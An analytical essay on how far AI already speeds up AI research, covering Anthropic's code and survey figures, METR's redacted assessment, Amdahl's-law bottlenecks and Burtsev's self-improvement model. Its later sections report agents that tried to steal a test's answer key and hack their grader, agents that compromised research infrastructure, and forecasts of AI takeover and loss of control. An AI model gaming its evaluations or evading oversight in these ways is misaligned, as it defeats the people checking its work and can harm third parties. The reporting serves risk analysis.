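### Counting code

Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic's staff merged into the company's codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%, according to Anthropic. Infobae reported that an October securities filing put the September share at over 90%. The May figure may slightly understate Claude's share of authorship, because the tracking misses some of Claude's lines and ordinary programs generate some of the lines not credited to it.

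But Claude's share of the lines of code overstates its share of the work. An engineer may spend a morning working out why a training run is unstable and then fix it by changing one line. And people at Anthropic still direct and review much of what Claude writes.

Output per engineer has grown even faster. It stayed level from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The October filing put the figure at over 45 times for the third quarter, though the code may not have been counted in the same way. If research kept pace with code, a factor of 45 would let Anthropic do a year's research in about eight days.

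Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has examined what the factor of 8 implies. If work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise even the output of code only so far. Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding and half reading, thinking and talking to colleagues, and every project needs the two in the same proportion. If AI makes coding s times as fast, the number of finished projects rises by a factor of

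$$\frac{1}{\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2s}}$$

which is 1.78 when s is 8 and never reaches 2. The amount of code can't double either, because each project still needs the same amount. On these assumptions, an eightfold rise means that engineers now write far more code for each hour of thinking. Some of that code is surely useful, but it probably adds less than the code they would have written anyway. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with this way of modeling the problem.

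One of Anthropic's examples shows why the extra work is hard to value. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of software error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic wouldn't have had anyone spend four years on it, so the fixes reduced errors but didn't save the company four years of research time. People may take on tasks simply because AI does them quickly, so METR (2026) asked separately about gains in speed and gains in value in its May survey of AI use.

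### Asking the staff

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much as they could without any AI model, on projects they would have worked on anyway. That restriction should exclude most work like the 800 fixes. Anthropic still expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

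By October the answers were three times as high. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. That was double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the answers very weak evidence because they came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Speeding up individuals also doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

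Controlled experiments would be better evidence, but they have become difficult to run. In a trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers completed tasks 20% more slowly with AI tools than without them. When METR (2026) tried again with newer tools, many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who gain most from AI are presumably the most likely to refuse, so the new data probably understate the benefit. The early 2025 result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

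Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* treats the factor of 4 as doubtful and important, since a gain that large would mean much faster AI progress than its author expects. It proposes asking employees who understand the different meanings of "productive" and have thought about forecasting, even if they are not a representative sample. That seems right because the question is so easy to misunderstand.

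Staff surveys can also be wrong in the other direction. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used one to support its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, but found that the survey provided little evidence for it because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

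### Choosing the next step

Anthropic also tried to measure Claude's research judgment. It looked through sessions from early 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing, and found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour. Various Claude models read the session up to each of these moments and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

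Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026, a gain of about 17 of the 129 moments. Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly, so almost any sensible alternative could look good. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. These results therefore don't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. The improvement between models is more informative because all of them faced the same 129 moments. However, the judge was also a Claude model and may favor steps that a newer Claude would take.

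In September, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and took part in more than 90% of the August work in some way. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work that Claude led.

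Claude's share of the work does not by itself show how much faster the company moves. If Claude took over 26% of a fixed amount of work and the staff spent no time on that part, they would finish the rest in 74% of the time, and the company would move about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, if much of the 26% is work that Anthropic would otherwise have skipped.

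### Faster training at Google

The figure for AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, is much smaller, but its cause is much clearer. Language models from Google's Gemini family propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. *AlphaEvolve* (Google DeepMind, 2025) reported that the system had found a 23% speedup to a matrix-multiplication routine used in Gemini's own training, which cut total training time by 1%.

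The routine must have taken only about a twentieth of the training time, because a 23% speedup of the routine cut the training time by only 1%. Halving the training time would take 69 successive cuts of 1%. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centers, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources, a large but one-time gain.

These results are modest but more reliable than the workplace figures, because an engineer can run the old and new code on the same machine and compare them. Nobody can check the workplace figures this way, because Anthropic can't repeat the same year without Claude.

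OpenAI's records don't show how much AI has sped up the company's work as a whole. GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug its own training run, but it is unclear how much that mattered. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on short research tasks between March and October 2026, but this measures what the agents can do rather than how much faster the company works. The faster fall in pretraining loss does measure progress, but OpenAI credits automation with only part of that faster fall. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI says it is making strong progress toward an AI researcher by March 2028, which suggests that the company doesn't consider its current models to be one.

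### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on far more data than the publicly available figures. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on headcount, training compute and AI use. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that they also saw test scores for unreleased models and records attributing progress to specific staff.

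METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR's central estimate is that AECI rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

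Including unreleased models changes the result. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, and METR could place them on the same timeline as public models by using the date when most employees got access. Anthropic's earlier system card for Haiku 5.5, which didn't include these models, put the acceleration at 1.7. The table also shows how much the estimate depends on the method.

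| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR's main estimate from AECI | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyze the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

A factor of 1.1 would be hardly any acceleration. The factor of 1.4 also fits poorly with METR's conclusion. METR offers two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the second explanation is right, 1.4 understates the acceleration at Anthropic.

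Other problems affect every row of the table. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models already get nearly everything right. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look fast. METR therefore limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks" and is unsure how far it applies to other work.

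Even so, some well-informed people had not expected the finding. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase in pace. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, the pace without AI would be 1.2, which would mean that AI makes progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The total effect could be somewhat larger, because engineers were already using AI tools during the earlier period that METR used for comparison.

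The 80% figure applies to October 2026. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. It also reports that AI helps mainly as an assistant and cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Researchers at Anthropic told METR they saw "signs of life" in this area.

One objection to Anthropic's June essay, from Marcus, is that faster coding is not the same as progress toward better AI. METR answers this well. The test scores of finished models rose about twice as fast as before, and merging more code doesn't raise those scores by itself.

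The other objection is that the essay didn't separate AI's contribution from those of computing power, data and human work. Anthropic's models might have improved just as quickly if the company had bought more processors and hired more people. METR's answer is less complete here. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which removes the most obvious alternative. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's human workforce is still growing at about its old rate, which makes hiring a less likely explanation too. The effect of data is harder to separate, because better training data come largely from research. If Claude filtered the data with a method that a person devised, it isn't obvious how to divide the credit.

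### What Anthropic removed

METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit are not public. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the full version, says Anthropic redacted them. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, from which Anthropic could remove any information that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR says much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal.

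Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish defends the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but they would apply equally if the evidence were weak.

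The public version of Anthropic's August risk report said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Brinsa reports, the central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic added that it might plausibly have passed that level. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The difference between the versions matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling of the pace. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. One might have suspected Anthropic of wanting to look fast instead, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

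So the public can see fairly well how METR measured the acceleration, but has to take METR's explanation of the cause largely on trust. METR knows much more than its critics, and it criticized the redactions even though it acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies by doing so. Its 80% estimate deserves considerable weight, but is still an informed guess.

### From a doubled pace to faster researchers

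If AI has doubled the pace of progress, Cotra argues, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Models improve partly because companies use more training compute and partly because researchers find better methods. Let x be the share of earlier progress that came from better methods. If training compute keeps growing as before and the total pace doubles, methods have to improve faster by a factor of

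$$\frac{2 - (1 - x)}{x} = 1 + \frac{1}{x}$$

This equals 3 if x is 1/2 and 2.5 if x is 2/3. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and how much AI contributed to it.

Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labor. In a simple model where the two are equally important, the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of each, so making discoveries 2 to 3 times faster without more computing power for experiments would take 4 to 9 times as much labor. Cotra raises this to about 10 times, because researchers who work faster use up the easier ideas sooner. This would be equivalent to each researcher doing ten days of work in one day. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this by hiring more people, however many.

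Cotra is surprised that her figure of 10 is so close to the factor of 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. The agreement is weak support for either number, since METR distrusts the polls and Cotra's figure depends heavily on the assumption that labor and experiments are equally important. If labor counted for three quarters, it would have to rise by a factor of 2.5 to 4.3, rather than 4 to 9. If it counted for one quarter, it would have to rise by a factor of 16 to 81, which is more than even Anthropic's staff reported.

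## Do the decisions that people still make limit the pace of improvement?

A researcher with AI agents may do ten days' work in one, but still has to decide what to work on. As AI takes over coding and experiments, such decisions become a growing share of the remaining work and could eventually limit the pace of everything else.

In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The *Technical primer*, published in November by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes AI companies in general in much the same way. People also control the computing power.

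OpenAI's researchers mostly credit people with the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Staff in post-training and safety attributed all the main ideas to people. Some pretraining researchers had worked out solutions with Codex, and one said it had suggested important ideas. Researchers may remember their own contributions best, so the true share of AI ideas could be higher. One pretraining specialist claimed to be better than AI at spotting ideas worth pursuing, but was not at all confident that this would last.

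Very little of the text that OpenAI's agents produce is high-level planning. This is a weak measure, since a decision that redirects a whole team can fit in one sentence. Better evidence is that people had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

### Judging results and choosing questions

Chen and colleagues sort the 1,250 papers in their survey by what the system improves and by who checks the improvement. The system may improve its behavior in use, its weights, the evaluator that scores its outputs, or AI research itself. A person may review every change, an automatic score may guide the system while people audit the results, or the system may check and apply its own changes. Most of the work uses an automatic score and a human auditor.

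The survey also ranks evaluators by how far one can trust them.

| Rank | Evaluator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proof checkers and other formal verifiers | Cover few kinds of work |
| 2 | Program tests and benchmarks | A faulty program can pass |
| 3 | Trained judges, such as another language model | Limited by their own ability, and open to gaming |
| 4 | The model's own confidence or consistency | Cheapest, and easiest to game |

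Stronger verifiers go with stronger self-improvement throughout this ranking. Chen and colleagues call this a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law, but they cite an experiment that fits it well. Models from three companies criticized their own answers for ten rounds with no outside feedback, and the amount that changed from round to round fell by 55%. A single verification step in the third round was enough to raise the amount of change again.

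Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern in self-improving systems across 22 fields. Of 55 systems, 53 relied on exact answers, program tests, simulations or the reproduction of a known result. In economics, clinical decisions, law, history and philosophy, models know a good deal but only an expert can judge the work. The researchers found only one system in these five fields, a narrow one for classifying legal charges. Fields whose work was harder to verify tended to have fewer systems (a correlation of −0.75), and the correlation was still −0.67 after allowing for how much models know about each field. Part of the pattern may reflect what researchers find easy to study, as Chen and colleagues suggest about their own corpus.

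Research judgment is near the bottom of the ranking, and Chen and colleagues split it into two problems. One is judging whether a proposed direction is sound. Researchers can test models on this with SoundnessBench, a set of 1,099 proposals reconstructed from conference submissions and paired with the reviewers' soundness scores. Twelve leading models were consistently too optimistic about the proposals' soundness.

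The other problem is deciding which questions to consider, and noticing when one is no longer worth asking. A better verifier doesn't solve this, because it can only score answers to a question that someone has already chosen. For example, an automated laboratory might keep improving its filter for web pages long after synthetic text had made web pages unimportant, and its records would show valid tests and steady gains, with no sign that anything was wrong.

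A-Evolve-Training, an autonomous system that the survey also describes, shows that AI can already do some of the judging. It ran the post-training of a model with 30 billion weights over several weeks without human intervention. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry scored 0.87. Partway through, it detected that its internal score kept rising while outside results did not, and it began to treat a high internal score as a warning. But people had set the objective, and the system never had to judge whether it was worth pursuing.

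*Agon* (2026), a paper on another autonomous research system, reports that even after hundreds of rounds of refinement, no agent in the system could resolve some failures. Its builders expect agents to resolve more of these failures as models improve. Two of the researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) thought that AI could easily produce many ideas, and that the bottleneck was telling good ideas from bad ones.

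The boundary has probably moved already. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments. The model describes an experiment, a separate agent codes and runs it, and the model reads the report and plans the next one, with up to 40 hours on a single processor. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts at each of the eight tasks (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

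The quality of the models' final results has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. The tasks also gave quick, clear feedback. The best models now seem able to match experts at choosing experiments for a well-defined problem, but *TasteVal* does not test whether they can choose the problem, because people had already done that.

### The arithmetic of the remaining share

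Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 90 go on work that AI can speed up and 10 on decisions that only people can make. If AI makes its part ten times faster, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, so the whole becomes about 5.3 times faster. If AI did its part instantly, the ten days of decisions would remain, so the project could never become more than ten times faster. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. If h is the human share of the original work and s is the speedup of the rest, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

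$$S = \frac{1}{h + \dfrac{1-h}{s}}$$

In the example, human decisions rise from 10% to 53% of the project's duration, even though people are no slower than before. The table shows what happens as the human share shrinks.

| Human share of the original work | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
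| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |
| 0% | 10 | 100 | none |

Human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic when Claude began to produce much more code, so the company had Claude review every proposed change too. A test on past changes found that this automatic review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Claude's website. Staff now also have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue.

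*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into an economic model in which a 1% rise in the level of technology shrinks the human-only share of tasks by μ%. If μ is 1, each doubling of that level halves the human share and doubles the limit in the table, from 10 to 20 to 40. If μ is zero, the limit stays at 10 however good the technology becomes. So the pace depends more on how quickly the human share falls than on its size today, and nobody has measured that rate well.

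The formula, like the earlier example of a researcher who codes for half the week, assumes that every project needs the same mix of work. But extra code can partly replace careful planning, for instance by letting a team try three designs instead of choosing one. Kwa calculates that if Anthropic's code is as good line for line as it was before 2025, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. The code may well be less valuable per line than it was, but assuming a strict bottleneck is probably too pessimistic.

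### Lambert's case for lossy self-improvement

In his March 2026 Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that self-improvement is real but loses too much along the way to cause an explosion. He predicted that progress will be closer to linear than exponential.

Lambert's main argument is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at lowering a single loss or raising a single score, but the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. He says over 90% of the difficulty of good post-training is in gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance without making the model worse elsewhere. Agents have since made large gains on separate post-training benchmarks, but they could train a separate model for each one, so these gains don't refute his argument.

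He also expects diminishing returns from adding agents. A researcher can usefully direct three or four, and some people can manage 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 tasks a day. The agents are alike, so they tend to propose the same things. If each agent picks at random from the same 100 ideas, 100 agents will cover about 63 of them. A thousand agents will cover practically all 100, and ten thousand will add almost nothing.

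Lambert's last objection is that managers will keep arguing over who gets the billions of dollars' worth of computing power that research uses. He thinks this slows progress only slightly, but that better models won't solve the problem.

Anthropic argues that gains will compound even if Claude never develops good research judgment. Ideas like the Transformer are rare, and most other progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which Claude does well. Anthropic estimates that setting the direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If people spend most of their time on that part, each can direct far more research.

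The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. If setting the direction stays at 5% of the work, Anthropic can become at most 20 times faster. Gains can compound until it reaches that limit, but then the pace levels off and progress becomes linear again, as Lambert expects. Progress could still be fast, since a company working 20 times as fast would do a year's research in about 18 days.

To go beyond that limit without better AI judgment, Anthropic would need each human decision to set off more and more useful work. Lambert's point about similar agents matters here. If a researcher asks 1,000 agents for a better training method, that one decision leads to far more useful work when they explore 1,000 different possibilities than when they explore the same 100, because most of the work is then wasted on duplicates.

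The evidence since March is mixed. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once and over 10% ran at least 16, according to the same Russian report. So people can direct more agents than they did in the spring, but few have reached the numbers at which Lambert expects serious trouble. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has doubled, but this doesn't show whether the pace will keep increasing, because a single large gain in efficiency would look the same so far.

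### When does improvement feed on itself?

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, offers a way to tell fast progress from runaway progress. The model treats AI development as one system that includes people, computers and organizations. Its basic equation is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r\, f(x)\, e^{\Phi(x(t-\tau))}$$

Here x is AI's research ability, and r is the pace set by everything else, including money and human effort. The function f falls as the remaining problems get harder. Φ is the boost from AI. It depends on AI's ability a time τ earlier, because an improvement has to go through testing and training before it helps with further research.

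Whether progress runs away depends on how Φ and f change as x grows. Burtsev combines these changes into a single number:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

The gain, a, is how much a small improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research. The closure, χ, is the fraction of this gain that the development process passes on to the next model. The hardening, σ, is how much harder further progress becomes. R works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. If R is above 1, each improvement causes a larger one in the next cycle, and if it is below 1, the effect dies away.

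In one of Burtsev's scenarios, a is 3 and χ starts at 0.5, so a 1% improvement in AI raises research productivity by about 1.5%. But σ is 2, so the harder problems ahead lower productivity by 2%, and R is 1.5/2, or 0.75. As AI improves, χ rises to 0.88 while σ rises only to 2.5. R then reaches about 1.06, and each improvement starts to speed up the next. Later the problems become so hard that R falls below 1 again. A new idea, such as a better architecture, could open up easier problems and start another such period.

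The delay limits the speed of even runaway growth. However much a company spends, an advantage can grow by at most a factor of R in each cycle. With six-month cycles, the advantage can double every six months if R is 2. If R is 1.06, doubling takes at least six years, and nobody would notice the change at first.

Closure measures the share of AI-produced improvements that reach the next model, not how little people do. If AI produces 100 useful improvements a month, and staff test them promptly and put 90 into the next model, closure is 0.9 even though people approve every change. A fully autonomous system has a closure of only 0.2 if 80% of its improvements fail in testing or never reach the next model. People reduce closure when they can't keep up. If the same staff can handle only 100 improvements a month and AI begins to produce 1,000, closure falls to 0.1 at most. Human decisions can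 also lengthen the delay, but they need not prevent runaway growth if people make them quickly and well.

The table shows how long each of Burtsev's scenarios takes to reach general intelligence and then superintelligence, counting from 2026.

| Gain a | Years to general intelligence | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 (R always below 1) | 21.4 | 74.1 |
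| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

These aren't forecasts. Burtsev set the first row to match surveys in which experts expected general intelligence around 2050, and chose the gains to produce different kinds of behavior. Nobody has measured gain, closure or hardening in a real company. Comparing the rows is still useful because, even with R always below 1, feedback in the model brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. AI can therefore speed up its own development considerably without runaway growth.

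Companies also learn from one another. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and each also gets 0.4 from the other's advances. Neither could sustain runaway growth alone, but together they have an R of 1.1. So a company that keeps people in charge of its decisions could still be part of an industry with runaway growth.

METR's finding about Anthropic cannot settle whether R is above 1. More money or effort raises r and speeds up progress without affecting R. Estimating R would require following several generations of models and measuring how much each one helped with the next.

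### Processors and waiting time

A laboratory that never waited for human decisions would still have to wait for its experiments. How much this matters depends on whether research labor can replace computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this from data on four AI companies and got opposite answers from two models. In their basic model, labor replaces computing power easily, so AI researchers could speed up progress without many more processors. In the other, which accounts for experiments that have to grow along with the largest AI models, labor can hardly replace computing power at all.

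The size of experiments matters because it limits how many a company can run. A company with 100,000 processors can run 100 month-long tests at once if each needs 1,000 processors. If its models grow until a useful test needs 10,000, it can run only ten, however many AI researchers it has. Small tests are enough for many questions, but a method that works on a small model sometimes fails on a large one. The data end in 2024, before agents did much research, so they can't show which of the two models describes AI companies today.

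Choosing experiments 2.3 times as efficiently, as Opus 5.5 did, helps about as much as a processor 2.3 times as fast. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the estimated chance that choosing experiments better would alone lead to runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this substitution naive because their tasks may not represent research at a leading company.

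OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff how much of their team's computing power they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents and, separately, how many of its people. The median answers were 30% of the computing power and 40% of the people. These were guesses about a hypothetical trade, but they suggest that researchers see both agents and processors as scarce, and would rather lose colleagues than computing power.

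*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) also considers the time it takes to train new systems. If training takes three months, a company that works on one generation at a time can produce at most four a year, however quickly it designs them. It could produce more by training smaller models or improving an existing one, so this limit is flexible too.

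Construction is slower still. In one of Burtsev's examples, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as general intelligence, and the supply grows by about 28% a year. If a company reaches general intelligence with eight times the computing power needed for it, the company will have enough for superintelligence in about ten years, before the software is ready. If it starts with only twice the amount needed, this takes about 16 years, and hardware is the limit. These numbers are also illustrative, and better algorithms could reduce the amount of computing needed.

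### Decisions that people choose to keep

People could keep some decisions even after AI can make them. In June 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki wrote that deciding what is worth doing would be a key role for people in the long term. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* contrasts this with the company's earlier goal of fully autonomous research, and leaves open whether the reasons for the change are technical or social.

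The clearest example of a decision that people still make is whether to approve training. In July, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August, it restricted work on Astra because of the model's hacking abilities. Over the following week, the processors allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but other work made up for about 85% of the drop. By these figures, the total fell by about 2%. The restriction clearly slowed work on one class of models, but most of the computing power it freed went to other research.

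Pachocki expects such limits to become more important and progress to depend increasingly on how confident companies are in their monitoring (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). But keeping people involved slows a company down more as AI gets faster. When AI does its part ten times faster, a company that reserves 10% of the work for people loses about half the speed it could have. When AI is 100 times faster, the company loses more than nine tenths, and a competitor that gave up human decisions could move almost 11 times as fast, provided AI made those decisions well.

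## Does the limit, where it holds, make AI less dangerous?

A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions moves more slowly, which might be worthwhile if it made AI much safer. One could argue that a model unable to change the learning conditions people choose for it can never become much more capable than they allow, and so can never escape their control.

A model that can't improve itself isn't necessarily less dangerous. People choose a model's training conditions rather than its abilities, and they find out what it can do only by testing it. OpenAI, for example, had to restrict work on Astra because of hacking abilities that the company's own training had produced. Often, too, only security measures stop a model from altering its training, and those can fail.

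### Harm without self-improvement

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave a group of agents a test, and more than a thousand of them organized an attempt to steal the answer key from another AI company, Hugging Face. Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI, thought the agents clearly understood they were cheating and "just did not seem to care" (quoted in Brumfiel, 2026, *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*). They also tried to hack the grader that scored them, according to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. A grader is one of the conditions that people are supposed to control.

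The attack required no self-improvement. It hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei worries about a more capable group whose goals differ just as much from the ones people intended. He thinks that in 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast is speculative, but people could produce the extra ability it assumes through ordinary training.

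Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, made the general point two years earlier in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He argues that AI well short of superintelligence could hack computers, deceive people or control weapons, and that people could use it for biological or chemical attacks. The harm could be on the scale of a nuclear war or a pandemic. Salib concludes that if self-improvement is less likely than most people assume, regulators should pay more attention to these other dangers.

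Existing models already have some dangerous skills. Anthropic reports that in the first weeks of a cyber defense project, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. Defenders now struggle to fix vulnerabilities as fast as AI finds them, and an attacker with a similar model could look for the same ones.

### LeCun and Marcus on the risks

LeCun rejects the idea that AI could soon threaten humanity's existence. At Sciences Po, a university in Paris, he said on September 16 that language models are too limited to lead to humanlike intelligence. His argument does not depend on people controlling how AI is trained. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026) reports that he thinks only AI superior to people could cause the dangers Amodei describes. LeCun thinks such AI will probably exist one day,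 though not within three years. He considers widespread AI cyberattacks and AI-run bioterrorism unrealistic in the short term.

LeCun's doubts are more convincing for bioterrorism than for cyberattacks. To carry out a bioterrorist attack alone, an AI system would need to handle the physical world, which is where he thinks language models are weakest. But cyberattacks are carried out through code, and he has always granted that language models are good at code. A system could therefore break into a network without being more capable than its defenders at everything.

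LeCun also accuses Amodei of using ethics as cover for trying to capture the market. Even if he is right, that wouldn't make the warning false, and LeCun has a rival company. Alliancy observes that the world models he wants to build may be the ones to worry about. If LeCun is right about the weaknesses of language models, the danger may arrive later and from a different kind of network.

He would use existing rules to regulate uses of AI in fields such as health care and transport, but not the technology itself. Those rules would probably not cover the use that matters most for self-improvement, a company's use of AI in its own research.

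Marcus doubts that AI is close to improving itself without people, but he wants much stricter regulation. On September 29, the day technology executives met President Trump, Marcus said that self-regulation was "not enough" (PBS News, *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, 2026). A week later, he warned that AI would cost lives and that letting companies police themselves left infrastructure vulnerable (Moriarty, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, 2026).

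The two positions are compatible. If the main danger is that people give important jobs to unreliable systems, a limit on self-improvement doesn't reduce that danger, because a system that can't improve stays unreliable.

### When models build their successors

Anthropic thinks the risk would rise if the limit disappeared. Today's models occasionally behave in ways their developers didn't intend, and Anthropic warns that these faults could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control.

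Suppose a model behaves badly in one session out of 1,000, and the rate rises by 50% with each generation. After six generations it is about 11 in 1,000. If the rate instead halves with each generation, it falls to one in 64,000. The result depends on whether developers and their tools remove faults faster than new ones appear, and Anthropic admits that people might be unable to tell which is happening. Anthropic also describes a better outcome, in which models are aligned and capable enough to solve the problem themselves, or wise enough to stop.

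In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) thinks Anthropic understates the risk. He expects self-improvement to cut the time it takes to develop a new model from months to seconds, which is hard to believe while a single training run takes months. His worry that AI systems might communicate in ways people can't follow is more plausible, because it doesn't depend on such speed.

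A limit that held for a whole line of models would prevent this kind of compounding, but one that held only for each frozen model wouldn't, because a model's faults could still pass to its successor.

### Would an AI want a better successor?

Salib offers a different argument for doubting that AI will improve itself: it may have good reasons not to. (He uses words like "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how a system acts.) Many arguments for AI risk assume that a capable system could have almost any goal, that self-preservation and resources help with most goals, and that it is hard to give a system exactly the intended goals. Salib points out that these assumptions also apply to an AI considering whether to build a better one.

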